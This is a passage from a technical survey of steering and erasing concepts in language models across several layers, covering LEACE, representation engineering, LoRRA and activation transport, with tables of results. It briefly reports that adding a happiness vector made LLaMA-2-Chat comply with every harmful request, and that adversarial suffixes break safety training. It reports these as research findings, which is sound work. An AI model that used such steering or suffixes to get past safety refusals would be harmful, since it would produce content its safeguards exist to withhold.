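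Starting the edits in the first layers is risky because those layers don't yet represent the board reliably (the probe's error is 11.3% after layer 1 and 3.4% after layer 4). If the edits start too late, too few layers remain to compute the new legal moves. The best starting layer is unclear, since an appendix to the paper lists it as layer 5, with 0.22 errors. An earlier start also means more edited layers, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of starting at the right depth from the benefit of repeating the edit.

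### One direction per square is enough

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model records each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of whoever moves next, rather than as black or white. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for black and white. This explains the poor results of the earlier linear probes, which had suggested that the model stored the board in a complicated nonlinear form.

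*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retested both encodings and got 98.6% and 74.5%, the second for black and white. Knowing where discs have been placed, without tracking which have flipped, is enough to score higher than 74.5%. A linear probe for black and white therefore shows very little about the board the model has computed, and its direction would be a poor choice for an edit.

With the right labels, the edit is ordinary steering. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square at every layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.723 with no edit and 0.12 with the gradient method. Emptying a square left an average of 0.02 errors, against 2.73 with no edit and 0.11 with the gradient method.

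They also tried different sets of layers and found that the predictions changed only if the edit covered enough of them. They suggest that later layers may still use information that earlier layers wrote before the edit, or that the model may repair itself. They tested neither explanation. Editing more layers also makes the overall edit stronger, which may partly explain the result.

*MetaOthello* (2026), which studies transformers trained on more than one version of the game, also edits all eight layers. According to a footnote, this maximizes the strength of the steering but may overdo it. Directions found for one version of the rules worked nearly as well on boards from another, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. The model might use both sets in the same way, or editing every layer might be strong enough to work even with a rather inaccurate direction. Testing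 the edit at one layer would help distinguish these explanations.

Othello-GPT also stores some information about a square in more than one form. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for whether a disc flipped on the latest move. Subtracting it, without changing the "mine" and "yours" directions, reduced errors from 1.686 to 0.486. Such redundancy matters even more for erasure, which aims to leave the model with no value for the concept.

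### What linear erasure requires

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) define a concept as erased when the hidden state doesn't help a linear predictor to predict it. Let X be the hidden state and Z the concept's label, such as noun or verb. X *linearly guards* Z if, for any convex loss function, no predictor of the form b + WX has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. They prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same average hidden state.

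One half of the proof follows from the convexity of the loss. Convexity makes a linear predictor's average loss on a class at least as high as its loss at that class's average hidden state. If all classes share the same average, the predictor gives the same output there for every class, so it does no better than a constant predictor that always gives that output.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear one, with a constant shift, that moves the hidden states as little as possible in mean squared distance:

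r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W now stands for a whitening matrix, which rescales the hidden states so that all directions have equal variance and none are correlated. P projects onto the directions that vary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the part of x that is linearly related to the concept. For a concept with k classes, this removes at most k − 1 dimensions.

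An example from the paper's appendix shows why whitening helps. Suppose X₁ and Z are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the representation has coordinates X₁ and X₂ = X₁ + Z. Only X₂ is correlated with Z. Projecting out X₂ sets it to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead sets X₂ equal to X₁, which removes only Z, for a mean squared change of 1.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out a limit to this guarantee, which is that a linear score can still rank one class above another when their averages are equal. For example, a score could always be 0 for nouns, while for verbs it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, yet a random verb scores higher than a random noun 90% of the time.

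### Scrubbing every layer

Concept scrubbing applies LEACE throughout the model. Belrose and colleagues fit an eraser on the inputs to the first layer, apply it, run that layer on the scrubbed states, fit the next eraser on the output, and repeat for each remaining layer. They fit the erasers in sequence, rather than all on the unedited model, which would be easier, because each edit changes what later layers receive. For example, nouns and verbs might differ along direction a at layer 2 in the unedited model but along direction b after scrubbing at layer 1, so an eraser for a would miss the difference. Steering vectors raise the same problem, which is discussed in the next section. Fitting in sequence requires either storing all the hidden states, which took up to 500 GB, or recomputing them for each layer.

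Each eraser sits just after the normalization step, so it acts on the copy of the hidden state that the layer reads. The residual stream bypasses that step, so any layer without an eraser could still read whatever the stream contains about the concept.

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed parts of speech from seven language models, using labels from an automatic tagger and about 4 million tokens each for fitting and testing. They compared LEACE with SAL, an older method that also guards the concept but uses an orthogonal projection and ignores correlations between features. As a control, they erased random subspaces of the same dimension at every layer. The unigram row gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. All figures are in bits per byte of text.

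| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Unigram | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

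LEACE makes the smallest possible edit at a single layer, but when early runs repeated it at every layer, the hidden states of some models grew without limit at certain layers, until the output was no longer a number. SAL never caused this, because it uses an orthogonal projection, which can't lengthen a vector, while the slanted projection in LEACE can. Belrose and colleagues fixed the problem by mixing in just enough of the orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from rising. The mixture still makes the class averages equal.

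### Damage or dependence?

A damaged Othello-GPT would be very unlikely to produce the legal moves of the altered board by accident. A rise in loss is much harder to interpret, since it could mean the model depends on parts of speech or that the edit broke something else. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. The results support some reliance but don't show how much of the rise in loss it explains.

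In LLaMA 7B, the loss rises by 2.55 with SAL and 1.04 with LEACE. Both methods remove all the linear information about the concept, so at least 1.51 of the rise with SAL is damage from how it removes that information. LEACE probably causes some damage too. In three of the four Pythia models, the loss after LEACE is higher than the unigram baseline, and lacking one kind of information shouldn't make a model worse than a predictor that ignores context. Some of the later layers are probably getting inputs they can't process properly.

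The random control isn't a very strict test. It removes the same number of dimensions, but a few random directions out of hundreds or thousands usually contain little of the hidden state's variation, while the part-of-speech directions may contain a lot. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a better control, with random erasures matched for energy. It applies LEACE to BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, at each of 12 layers. Erasing negation at layer 6 reduced accuracy on a sentence-inference task from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it at some other layers helped. A concept can therefore be useful at some layers and harmful at others, which a single loss figure for scrubbing the whole model would hide.

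Another check is to restore the erased concept. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased linguistic properties from BERT's hidden states with INLP, an older method that trains a linear classifier, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail. They then supplied the correct labels as an extra input and retrained the final word-prediction step. If accuracy returns, the loss of the concept can account for the damage.

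For coarse parts of speech at the last layer, INLP removed 264 directions and lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.65%, and supplying the labels brought it up to 97.26%. This is fairly good evidence that word prediction depends on part-of-speech information. For grammatical relations between words, INLP had to remove 738 of the 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.05%, but random removal already lowered it to 12.31%, so this result is little evidence that prediction depends on those relations. A probe could detect where phrases start 85% of the time, yet removing this information from the last layer did not harm word prediction.

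Later work favors gentler erasers. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that random projections did more harm than INLP in two of three cases, but never more than LEACE or a simple projection along the difference in averages. The choice of eraser also affects which layers seem important. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

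The rise in loss after scrubbing can also understate how much a model depends on a concept, because linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces that the model may still use. The rise is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on that dependence.

### How an erased concept comes back

Othello offers a simple example of how a later layer could rebuild an erased concept. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. Neither the owner nor the turn alone reveals the color, so a linear eraser for color would remove some clues from disc placement but leave the owner and the turn mostly intact. The next MLP could combine them to recover the color.

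Elazar and colleagues measured this kind of recovery in BERT. They erased part-of-speech information at one layer and trained new probes on every later layer. When the model could see the word being probed, erasing at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' scores by only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points. Erasing at a higher layer lowered them by 16.57 to 46.39 points.

The pattern reversed when the word was hidden and BERT had to infer it from the context. After erasure at layer 2, probes at later layers scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, not much above the 31.76% from always guessing the most common class. A likely explanation is that BERT can still infer the part of speech from a visible word but has fewer clues when the word is hidden. Whether an erasure needs repeating may therefore depend on what else the model can infer the concept from.

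Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, found an even faster recovery. Their model estimates a galaxy's redshift, a measure of its distance, from images and brightness readings. They used LEACE to erase how spread out the galaxy looks from the output of the first of 12 blocks. The share of variance a linear probe could explain (R²) fell from 0.903 to zero. It was back at 0.909 after the next block's attention step, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model. They fitted and tested the eraser on the average over all tokens, so the information may have survived in the differences between tokens.

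But the recovery was less complete than it appeared from the probe. The R² for redshift at the end of the encoder was still 0.054 lower than normal, while a control eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered it by only 0.011. Apparently, the rebuilt information either did not fully replace the original or came too late for some of the computation.

Scrubbing counters such recovery by erasing the concept again before each layer. An MLP can still combine nonlinear traces of the concept and use the result internally before the next erasure. Researchers nevertheless use scrubbing to test what models depend on. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), for instance, scrubs syntactic features from models trained on translation and semantic parsing to see how their predictions change.

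Erasing more directions at one point can be an alternative to erasing at more layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that pass the hidden state through the same layers several times. In one, Ouro, removing a single concept direction during the second loop changed none of 42 answers, because later loops rebuilt what was missing. Removing ten related directions in the same loop left 6 of the 42 answers unchanged. In another model, Huginn, removing one direction only in the last stretch of computation left 17 of 28 answers unchanged, the same number as removing it throughout.

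*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that targets nonlinear as well as linear traces of a concept by keeping only a chosen number of dimensions. Keeping fewer dimensions makes the concept harder to recover but leaves less room for everything else in the hidden state. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can remove every nonlinear trace of a concept without doing other damage, unless they know in detail how the data was generated.

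## Representation engineering: recomputing the edit at each layer

In steering, as in scrubbing, an edit at one layer changes the hidden states that later edits act on. To deal with this, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed recomputing the steering vector at each layer in *Representation Engineering*. Their paper did much to make multi-layer control common. Researchers had traditionally steered at a single layer, according to *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), which lists the paper among those that moved to several layers or all of them. LLaMA-2-Chat 13B refused every harmful request in one test set, but it complied with all of them when Zou and colleagues added a happiness vector at several layers.

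### Reading vectors and contrast vectors

A reading vector is one fixed direction per layer. To find one for honesty, Zou and colleagues put the same text into two prompts, one asking for honesty and the other for dishonesty. They record the hidden states at matching tokens, subtract one from the other, and flip the sign of every other difference. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Without the sign flips, PCA would miss a direction that all the differences share, because it measures variation around the average. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.

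The same reading vector applies to every input. A contrast vector is specific to one input, x. The model processes x with each of the two prompts, and the vector at layer l is

c_l(x) = h_l(x⁺) − h_l(x⁻)

where x⁺ is the input with "Give a truthful answer" and x⁻ is the input with "Give an untruthful answer". A question about vaccines therefore gets a different vector from a question about Mount Everest.

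A direction that detects a concept well may still do little to change it. Zou and colleagues tested this with utility, how good or bad a described situation is. The direction from logistic regression classified situations most accurately but hardly changed the text the model wrote. The direction given by the difference between the two class averages did best overall.

### Three operators

Zou and colleagues apply a vector v, already multiplied by its coefficient, with one of three operators. Linear combination is ordinary steering, with v either added or subtracted, and projection is the projecting out described earlier. The piecewise operator is new:

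h' = h + sign(h·v)v

The edit pushes the hidden state further in whichever direction it already leans. This is useful for a concept like harmfulness, because adding a fixed vector could make every request look harmful to the model.

They tested the edit on Vicuna-13B with 250 harmful and 250 harmless instructions. The unedited model refused only 16% of the harmful instructions when they were followed by an adversarial suffix, a string of near-gibberish that breaks the model's safety training. Linear combination raised this to 81% and the piecewise operator to 83%. Without an attack, the model followed 94% of the harmless instructions before the edit, 86% with linear combination and 88% with the piecewise operator. The piecewise operator matched or beat linear combination on every measure, by at most six percentage points.

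The piecewise operator could reinforce itself when applied at several layers. If an early edit pushes the hidden state to one side, the sign at the next layer is more likely to be the same, in which case the next edit pushes the state further in that direction. This helps if the first sign was right but compounds the error if it was wrong.

### The cascading effect

Zou and colleagues warn of a "cascading effect": changes at earlier layers can propagate to later ones and weaken contrast vectors computed in advance. Their remedy is sequential re-estimation. For a 7-billion-parameter model with target layers 8, 11, 14 and so on, it works like this:

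1. Run the input with both prompts as far as layer 8 and compute c_8.
2. Add 0.25·c_8 to the hidden states at layer 8.
3. With that edit in force, continue to layer 11 and compute c_11.
4. Add 0.25·c_11, and repeat up to the last target layer.

This takes more than three times the usual inference compute, because the model has to process each input on its own and with each of the two prompts, and the prompts make the text longer. Reading vectors add almost no compute at this stage because they are computed beforehand.

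Recomputing the contrast vector can correct for earlier edits only if later layers respond to them nonlinearly. Suppose the concept's value is 5 with the truthful prompt and 1 with the untruthful one, so the difference is 4. Adding a quarter of this difference to both runs gives 6 and 2, which still differ by 4. If the next layers pass these values on unchanged, the recomputed vector is the same as the original and the next edit adds another full unit. The same holds for any linear processing, because the earlier edit cancels out in the subtraction.

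Recomputation also doesn't stop the edits from adding up. If the contrast vectors at eight layers were identical and reached the output unchanged, eight edits with a coefficient of 0.25 would shift the output by twice the full difference between the prompts. Scrubbing avoids this because an eraser has nothing to remove if the previous one removed the concept and no layer has restored it. Sequential transport maps also avoid it because they steer only the source examples before measuring the gap to the target again, as *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes. In the example above, the gap would shrink from 4 to 3.

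### LoRRA: training the shift into the weights

Zou and colleagues also developed Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA), which removes the need to compute contrast vectors for every input. It trains low-rank adapters, small matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix while the original weights stay frozen. The adapters are applied to the query and value matrices, which help determine which tokens attention draws from and what information it copies.

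For each training text x, LoRRA sets a target at each chosen layer:

t_l = h_l(x) + α·c_l(x) + β·v_l

Here h_l is the original model's hidden state, c_l is the contrast vector and v_l is an optional reading vector. The loss is the distance between the adapted model's hidden states h̃_l and these targets, summed over the chosen layers:

L = Σ_l ‖m(h̃_l(x) − t_l)‖₂

The mask m is zero before the response begins, so only the response tokens count. For honesty, Zou and colleagues used α = 5 and β = 0, adapters of rank 8, and only 40 to 80 training steps with 16 examples per step. The examples came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. After training, the adapters can be merged into the weights, so the edited model runs as fast as the original.

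LoRRA can avoid the cascading effect even though all its targets come from the original model, because the adapters train together and each can adjust to the changes made by the others. If earlier adapters have already brought layer 14 to its target, the adapter there needs to change little. LoRRA is therefore closer to setting a value than to adding a vector at every layer.

LoRRA can also change a model's behavior over many steps. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that scores how players treat others, it lowered the 7B model's immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while the game reward barely changed. Researchers have since used LoRRA as a baseline on MASK, a benchmark for honesty.

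### The TruthfulQA results

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. In its MC1 version, a model scores a point if it gives the one correct option a higher probability than any of the false ones. Zou and colleagues reported these accuracies, in percent, for two LLaMA-2-Chat models:

| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
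| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The contrast vector set a record at the time and brought the 13B model close to GPT-4. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but people still often cite the comparison to argue for multi-layer control.

The appendix lists a coefficient of 0.25 for contrast vectors, applied at every third layer from 8 to 29 in the 7B model (eight layers) and from 10 to 37 in the 13B model (ten layers). The LoRRA adapters were at every second layer from 10 to 18 in the 7B model, because later layers proved unstable, and at every third layer from 10 to 37 in the 13B model. LoRRA's α of 5 isn't comparable with the 0.25 because it sets the distance to a target that the adapters may fall well short of.

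The contrast vector beat the reading vector by 13.8 points on the smaller model and 11.6 on the larger one. This gap is weak evidence about the value of spreading an edit, because a contrast vector depends on the question and benefits from two extra prompts at test time. The comparison doesn't include a contrast vector at a single layer, which would show what the extra layers contribute, at least if the total strength were the same. It also doesn't include contrast vectors computed in advance for all the layers, which would show what recomputation contributes.

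LoRRA achieved about two thirds of the contrast vector's gain without using the contrasting prompts on the test questions, so much of the gain seems possible without computing a new contrast vector for each question. The result doesn't show how many layers are necessary either, because LoRRA also edits several.

### How much a single layer can do

The best-replicated part of the TruthfulQA work is using the truthfulness direction to pick answers. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) got 57.9% this way on the 7B model, compared with the original 58.2%, and its 13B and 70B results were also within half a point of the originals. This confirms that the direction can identify true answers, but not that adding it makes the model choose them.

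*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) tested control with a reading vector at only one layer, using the original code. MC1 accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 28.4% to 46.8% on the base version of Llama 2-7B, from 29.1% to 43.7% on the 13B version, and from 31.5% to 38.5% on Gemma-7B, so a large gain doesn't require many layers. These results aren't directly comparable with the original reading-vector results, because Yin and colleagues used base models rather than chat models and tuned the coefficient on TruthfulQA questions. Zou and colleagues had deliberately used unrelated data to find their reading vectors.

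Yin and colleagues' own method scored higher still, at 58.1%, although it was trained on TruthfulQA answers. It learned vectors for 32 attention heads in Llama 2-7B. How researchers obtain the vectors may matter more than how many layers they edit.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found a clearer advantage to steering at several layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that handles text, images and sound, steering at the layer where a probe worked best had no more effect than a random direction. Spreading normalized vectors across layers from roughly halfway to three quarters of the way through the model worked much better. Steering towards joy this way raised perplexity on ordinary text from 5.62 to 8.39, with almost no change in a separate fluency score. Part of the advantage comes from not relying on a single bad layer, such as the one where the probe worked best. Spreading the edit had the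 same kind of benefit in the toy model, and this benefit doesn't require the edits to reinforce one another.

### Whether recomputation helps

The same vector can work at several depths without adjustment. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), a vector from layer 13 also steered the model at other layers. The effect was larger at some earlier layers but dropped steeply around layer 17. However, this experiment edited only one layer at a time, so no earlier edit had changed the hidden states. *First-Order Steering* edits all layers together, using vectors computed simultaneously, and reports no degradation of the output. Recomputing the vector at each layer is therefore not always necessary to preserve output quality.

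Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *TopoSteer*. They steered five Llama and Qwen models towards six personality traits and views, and measured the probability of the answer matching the trait or view on yes-or-no questions. In one version, they computed all the vectors on the unsteered model. In the other, they added the edits one layer at a time and recomputed the vectors from about 700 pairs of examples with the earlier edits active.

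With the main rule for choosing layers, recomputation lowered the score in eight of ten comparisons, by an average of 0.4 percentage points. With an older rule, it raised the score in six of ten, by an average of about 0.1 points. One would expect changes this small if the earlier edits mostly cancel out in the subtraction.

The test is weaker than it looks, however, because Nguyen and colleagues also chose the layers again after each edit and took them in order of score, not depth. If the second layer chosen comes earlier in the network than the first, the first edit can't affect the second layer's vector, and the first layer's vector isn't recomputed to account for the second edit. They also edited only two or three layers, so the results may not carry over to the eight or ten edited in the original work.

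The strongest result in favor of re-estimation involves several concepts at once. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, using a separate layer for each trait. They trained each later probe on a mixture of unsteered hidden states and hidden states that the earlier vectors had shifted by random amounts. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5.

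| | Perplexity | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Probes trained independently | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
| Probes trained in sequence | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |

Sequential training had a much larger effect on every trait and did less damage to fluency, so the improvement can't come from weaker steering. The random shifts probably explain why sequential training helped so much here. Subtracting two averages cancels a shift they share, but a probe trained on the shift at many strengths becomes insensitive to that direction. The new vector then overlaps less with the earlier ones. Vectors for traits such as extraversion and openness otherwise overlap considerably, and steering one also moves the other.

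This is a solution to interference between concepts, where one edit may strengthen or cancel another. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) also identify this risk in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) suggests that vectors for two traits at different layers can amplify each other until the text becomes incoherent. When one concept is repeated across layers, however, the overlap between vectors is usually intended, and a probe trained to ignore all earlier shifts might even discard the direction needed at the next layer.

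## Edits fitted jointly across layers: activation transport and feedback control

A fixed steering vector shifts every hidden state by the same amount. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces activation transport, or AcT. The method records a model's activations on undesired text, such as toxic sentences, and on desired text, then fits a map that turns the first distribution into the second. Each layer gets its own map, and later maps take the earlier ones into account.

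### A straight line for each coordinate

Estimating a map between two distributions in thousands of dimensions would take far more than a few hundred sentences. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore treat each coordinate separately. They average its value over the tokens of each sentence, which leaves one list of numbers for the undesired sentences and another for the desired ones. In one dimension, the cheapest way to turn one list into the other is to keep the order, so that the smallest value goes to the smallest, the second smallest to the second smallest, and so on. They sort both lists, pair the values by rank and fit a straight line, T(a) = ωa + β, that minimizes

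Σ (b_i − ωa_i − β)²

Here a_i and b_i are the i-th smallest values in the undesired and desired lists. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = m_b − ωm_a, where m_a and m_b are the two averages. Putting this back into the sum and solving for ω gives

ω = Σ (a_i − m_a)(b_i − m_b) / Σ (a_i − m_a)²

(The published formula has the squared deviations of b in the denominator, apparently a misprint.)

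Suppose a coordinate takes the values 2, 4 and 6 on undesired sentences and 9, 10 and 11 on desired ones. Then ω = 4/8 = 0.5 and β = 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8, so the map sends 2 to 9, 4 to 10 and 6 to 11. Adding the difference between the averages, 6, would give 8, 10 and 12, and both 8 and 12 lie outside the desired range. This simpler version, which fixes ω at 1, is called Mean-AcT, and the full version is called Linear-AcT.

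A strength λ between 0 and 1 mixes the old value with the new one:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

With λ = 0.5, a value of 4 becomes 7, halfway to its destination. The transport is complete at λ = 1, which gives λ a natural stopping point that an ordinary steering coefficient lacks. When Rodríguez and colleagues made Gemma2-2B write about chosen concepts, Linear-AcT did best near λ = 1, where the median share of sentences containing the concept was 87%. Mean-AcT peaked near 2.5. ITI, an older method that adds vectors from linear classifiers, needed about 5 for a similar result.

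The map can do harm by changing values that don't need it. In the example, it would send 10, a typical desired value, to 13. To remove a behavior, Rodríguez and colleagues therefore apply the map only to values within the range they saw in undesired text, here 2 to 6. This protects desired values less well when the desired and undesired ranges overlap.

### Fitting the maps in order

The same problem can arise between layers. Suppose the next layer passes the coordinate on unchanged. If both maps are fitted on the unedited model, they are identical. The first moves a value from 4 to 10, and without the range limit the second moves it again, to 13. To avoid this cascading effect, Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps in sequence, as in concept scrubbing, with the earlier maps in force. The second map is then fitted to undesired values of 9, 10 and 11, so it has nothing to change.

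It works only if the desired sentences bypass the earlier maps. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* describes the method that way, but in the original paper's formal definition, both sets of sentences pass through the maps. Under that definition, the desired values in the example would be 12.5, 13 and 13.5, and the second map would again send 10 to 13.

In their main test, Rodríguez and colleagues had two models continue 1,000 prompts known to provoke toxic text, counted the toxic continuations with a classifier, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia sentences.

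| | Gemma2-2B: toxic (%) | Gemma2-2B: perplexity | Llama3-8B: toxic (%) | Llama3-8B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4.17 | 13.98 | 5.80 | 9.06 |
| ITI | 0.74 | 14.90 | 1.60 | 9.48 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54 | 14.21 | 1.38 | 9.56 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56 | 14.79 | 1.35 | 9.56 |

Matching the spread of the values, the main feature of Linear-AcT, made no clear difference here, since the plain shift worked equally well. On TruthfulQA, matching the spread added about 0.9 percentage points on Gemma and 0.3 on Llama. Linear-AcT also lowered Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 53.1% to 51.3%.

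Rodríguez and colleagues tested what in-order fitting contributes by comparing it with fitting all the maps at once on the unedited model. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* repeated the comparison.

| Experiment | Toxic (%), all at once | Toxic (%), in order | Perplexity, all at once | Perplexity, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Gemma2-2B, Mean-AcT | 0.62 | 0.54 | 14.11 | 14.21 |
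| Original, Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT | 0.65 | 0.56 | 14.54 | 14.79 |
| Original, Llama3-8B, Mean-AcT | 1.40 | 1.38 | 9.35 | 9.56 |
| Original, Llama3-8B, Linear-AcT | 1.38 | 1.35 | 9.38 | 9.56 |
| Repeat, Gemma2-2B, Mean-AcT | 1.12 | 0.68 | 14.53 | 14.92 |
| Repeat, Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT | 0.95 | 1.00 | 14.75 | 14.98 |
| Repeat, Llama3-8B, Mean-AcT | 1.78 | 1.21 | 9.36 | 9.83 |
| Repeat, Llama3-8B, Linear-AcT | 1.87 | 1.68 | 9.35 | 9.48 |

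In the original experiments, the differences in toxicity are within the variation between runs. The repeat shows a more convincing benefit for Mean-AcT, but not for Linear-AcT.

Perplexity rose in all eight comparisons, and the in-order edits look slightly stronger. This is a bit surprising, because if maps fitted all at once mainly corrected the same thing twice, fitting them in order should weaken the total edit and do less damage. Later layers may partly oppose the earlier edits, as Patrawala and colleagues found with the layers' own outputs, which would leave the later maps a larger gap to close than in the unedited model. A simple test would be to compare the sizes of the two sets of maps.

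### Training all the maps together

In-order fitting still fixes each map without considering its effect on later layers. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, train all the maps together instead. Their method, LinEAS, keeps the straight-line maps and minimizes

L = Σ_l Δ(ξ_l, η_l)

where ξ_l stands for the undesired examples at layer l after every map up to that point, and η_l for the desired examples in the unedited model. For each coordinate, Δ pairs the values by rank and averages the squared differences, then it adds up the results. Gradient descent adjusts each map according to the mismatch at its own layer and at all later ones.

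Joint training can correct differences that fitting one layer at a time misses. For example, suppose two coordinates, x and y, are always equal in desired text, either both +1 or both −1, and always opposite in undesired text. Each coordinate is +1 half the time in both kinds of text, so a method that fits one layer at a time leaves them unchanged. But if the next layer computes x + y, the result is 2 or −2 on desired text and always 0 on undesired text. No straight-line map at that layer can turn a constant into two different values. Joint training can instead reverse the sign of y one layer earlier, which keeps the distribution of y the same and makes the sums match.

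The headline results use the best type of layer for each method, so they mix the effect of joint training with the effect of placement. An appendix compares LinEAS and Linear-AcT more cleanly by applying both at the same places. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted both methods with only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The figures are percentages of toxic continuations.

| | No edit | Layer norms, Linear-AcT | Layer norms, LinEAS | Attention outputs, Linear-AcT | Attention outputs, LinEAS |
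|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.00 | 1.35 | 0.73 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30 | 5.62 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 2.30 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00 | 2.75 | 1.07 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92 | 2.77 | 1.88 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

LinEAS did much better than Linear-AcT at the normalization layers, where Linear-AcT made DeepSeek more toxic. The two methods differed little at the attention outputs, although LinEAS did better there on three of the four models when tested with a harder set of prompts. This comparison is the best evidence in this group of papers that coordinating the maps helps, but the benefit depends heavily on where the maps are applied.

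LinEAS's advantage also depends on the amount of data. With 1,024 sentences of each kind and each method at its preferred layers, LinEAS led by at most 0.13 percentage points on three models and was 0.28 points worse on DeepSeek. The caption to these results describes a much larger advantage than they show. The amount of data may matter because maps fitted to 32 sentences contain a lot of sampling error, which in-order fitting passes on from layer to layer. It may also matter because 1,000 small training steps are gentler than an exact fit to so few examples. A version of LinEAS that trained each map by gradient descent on only its own layer's mismatch would separate the effect of gradual training from that of coordination between layers.

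LinEAS maps also combine better than Linear-AcT maps. Rodríguez and colleagues trained maps for concepts such as "elephant" and "fishing" separately and then applied two at a time. Both concepts appeared in 1.3% of sentences with Linear-AcT and about 16% with LinEAS, or 19% when they added a penalty that limits how many coordinates the maps change. But when maps were applied one at a time, the concept appeared in 73% of sentences with LinEAS and 82% with Linear-AcT, so LinEAS maps may combine better simply because weaker edits interfere less with each other.

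### How much of the model to edit

The LinEAS experiments include a rough test of layer coverage using contrastive activation addition (CAA), the plain difference of averages. On Gemma2-2B, adding the vector at the middle layer alone didn't reduce toxicity. Adding each layer's own vector at every layer reduced it from 4.00% to 0.80%, but perplexity rose from 14.79 to 23.52 and MMLU accuracy fell from 53.0% to 26.9%, close to random guessing. On DeepSeek-7B, perplexity exceeded 1,000. Incoherent text is rarely toxic, so the low toxicity scores are weak evidence that the edit worked as intended.

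Both versions used the same strength at each edited layer. The all-layer edit was therefore much stronger in total, so comparing them isn't a fair test of coverage.

With the sparsity penalty in LinEAS, Rodríguez and colleagues left about 99% of the coordinates in Qwen-7B unedited and got a similar reduction in toxicity as without it, with slightly better perplexity and MMLU accuracy. When they used a version of the penalty that favors dropping whole layers, the remaining edits on Gemma2-2B concentrated at similar depths for different concepts. Starting with edits to many layers and coordinates may therefore be useful mainly so that training can select which ones to keep.

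### Layers as time steps

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* borrows from the engineering of thermostats and autopilots. A controller measures the gap between where a system is and where it should be, then applies a correction, again and again. Here each layer is one time step, and the gap r(k) is the average desired state at layer k minus the average undesired state, after the edits at earlier layers. The edit at layer k is

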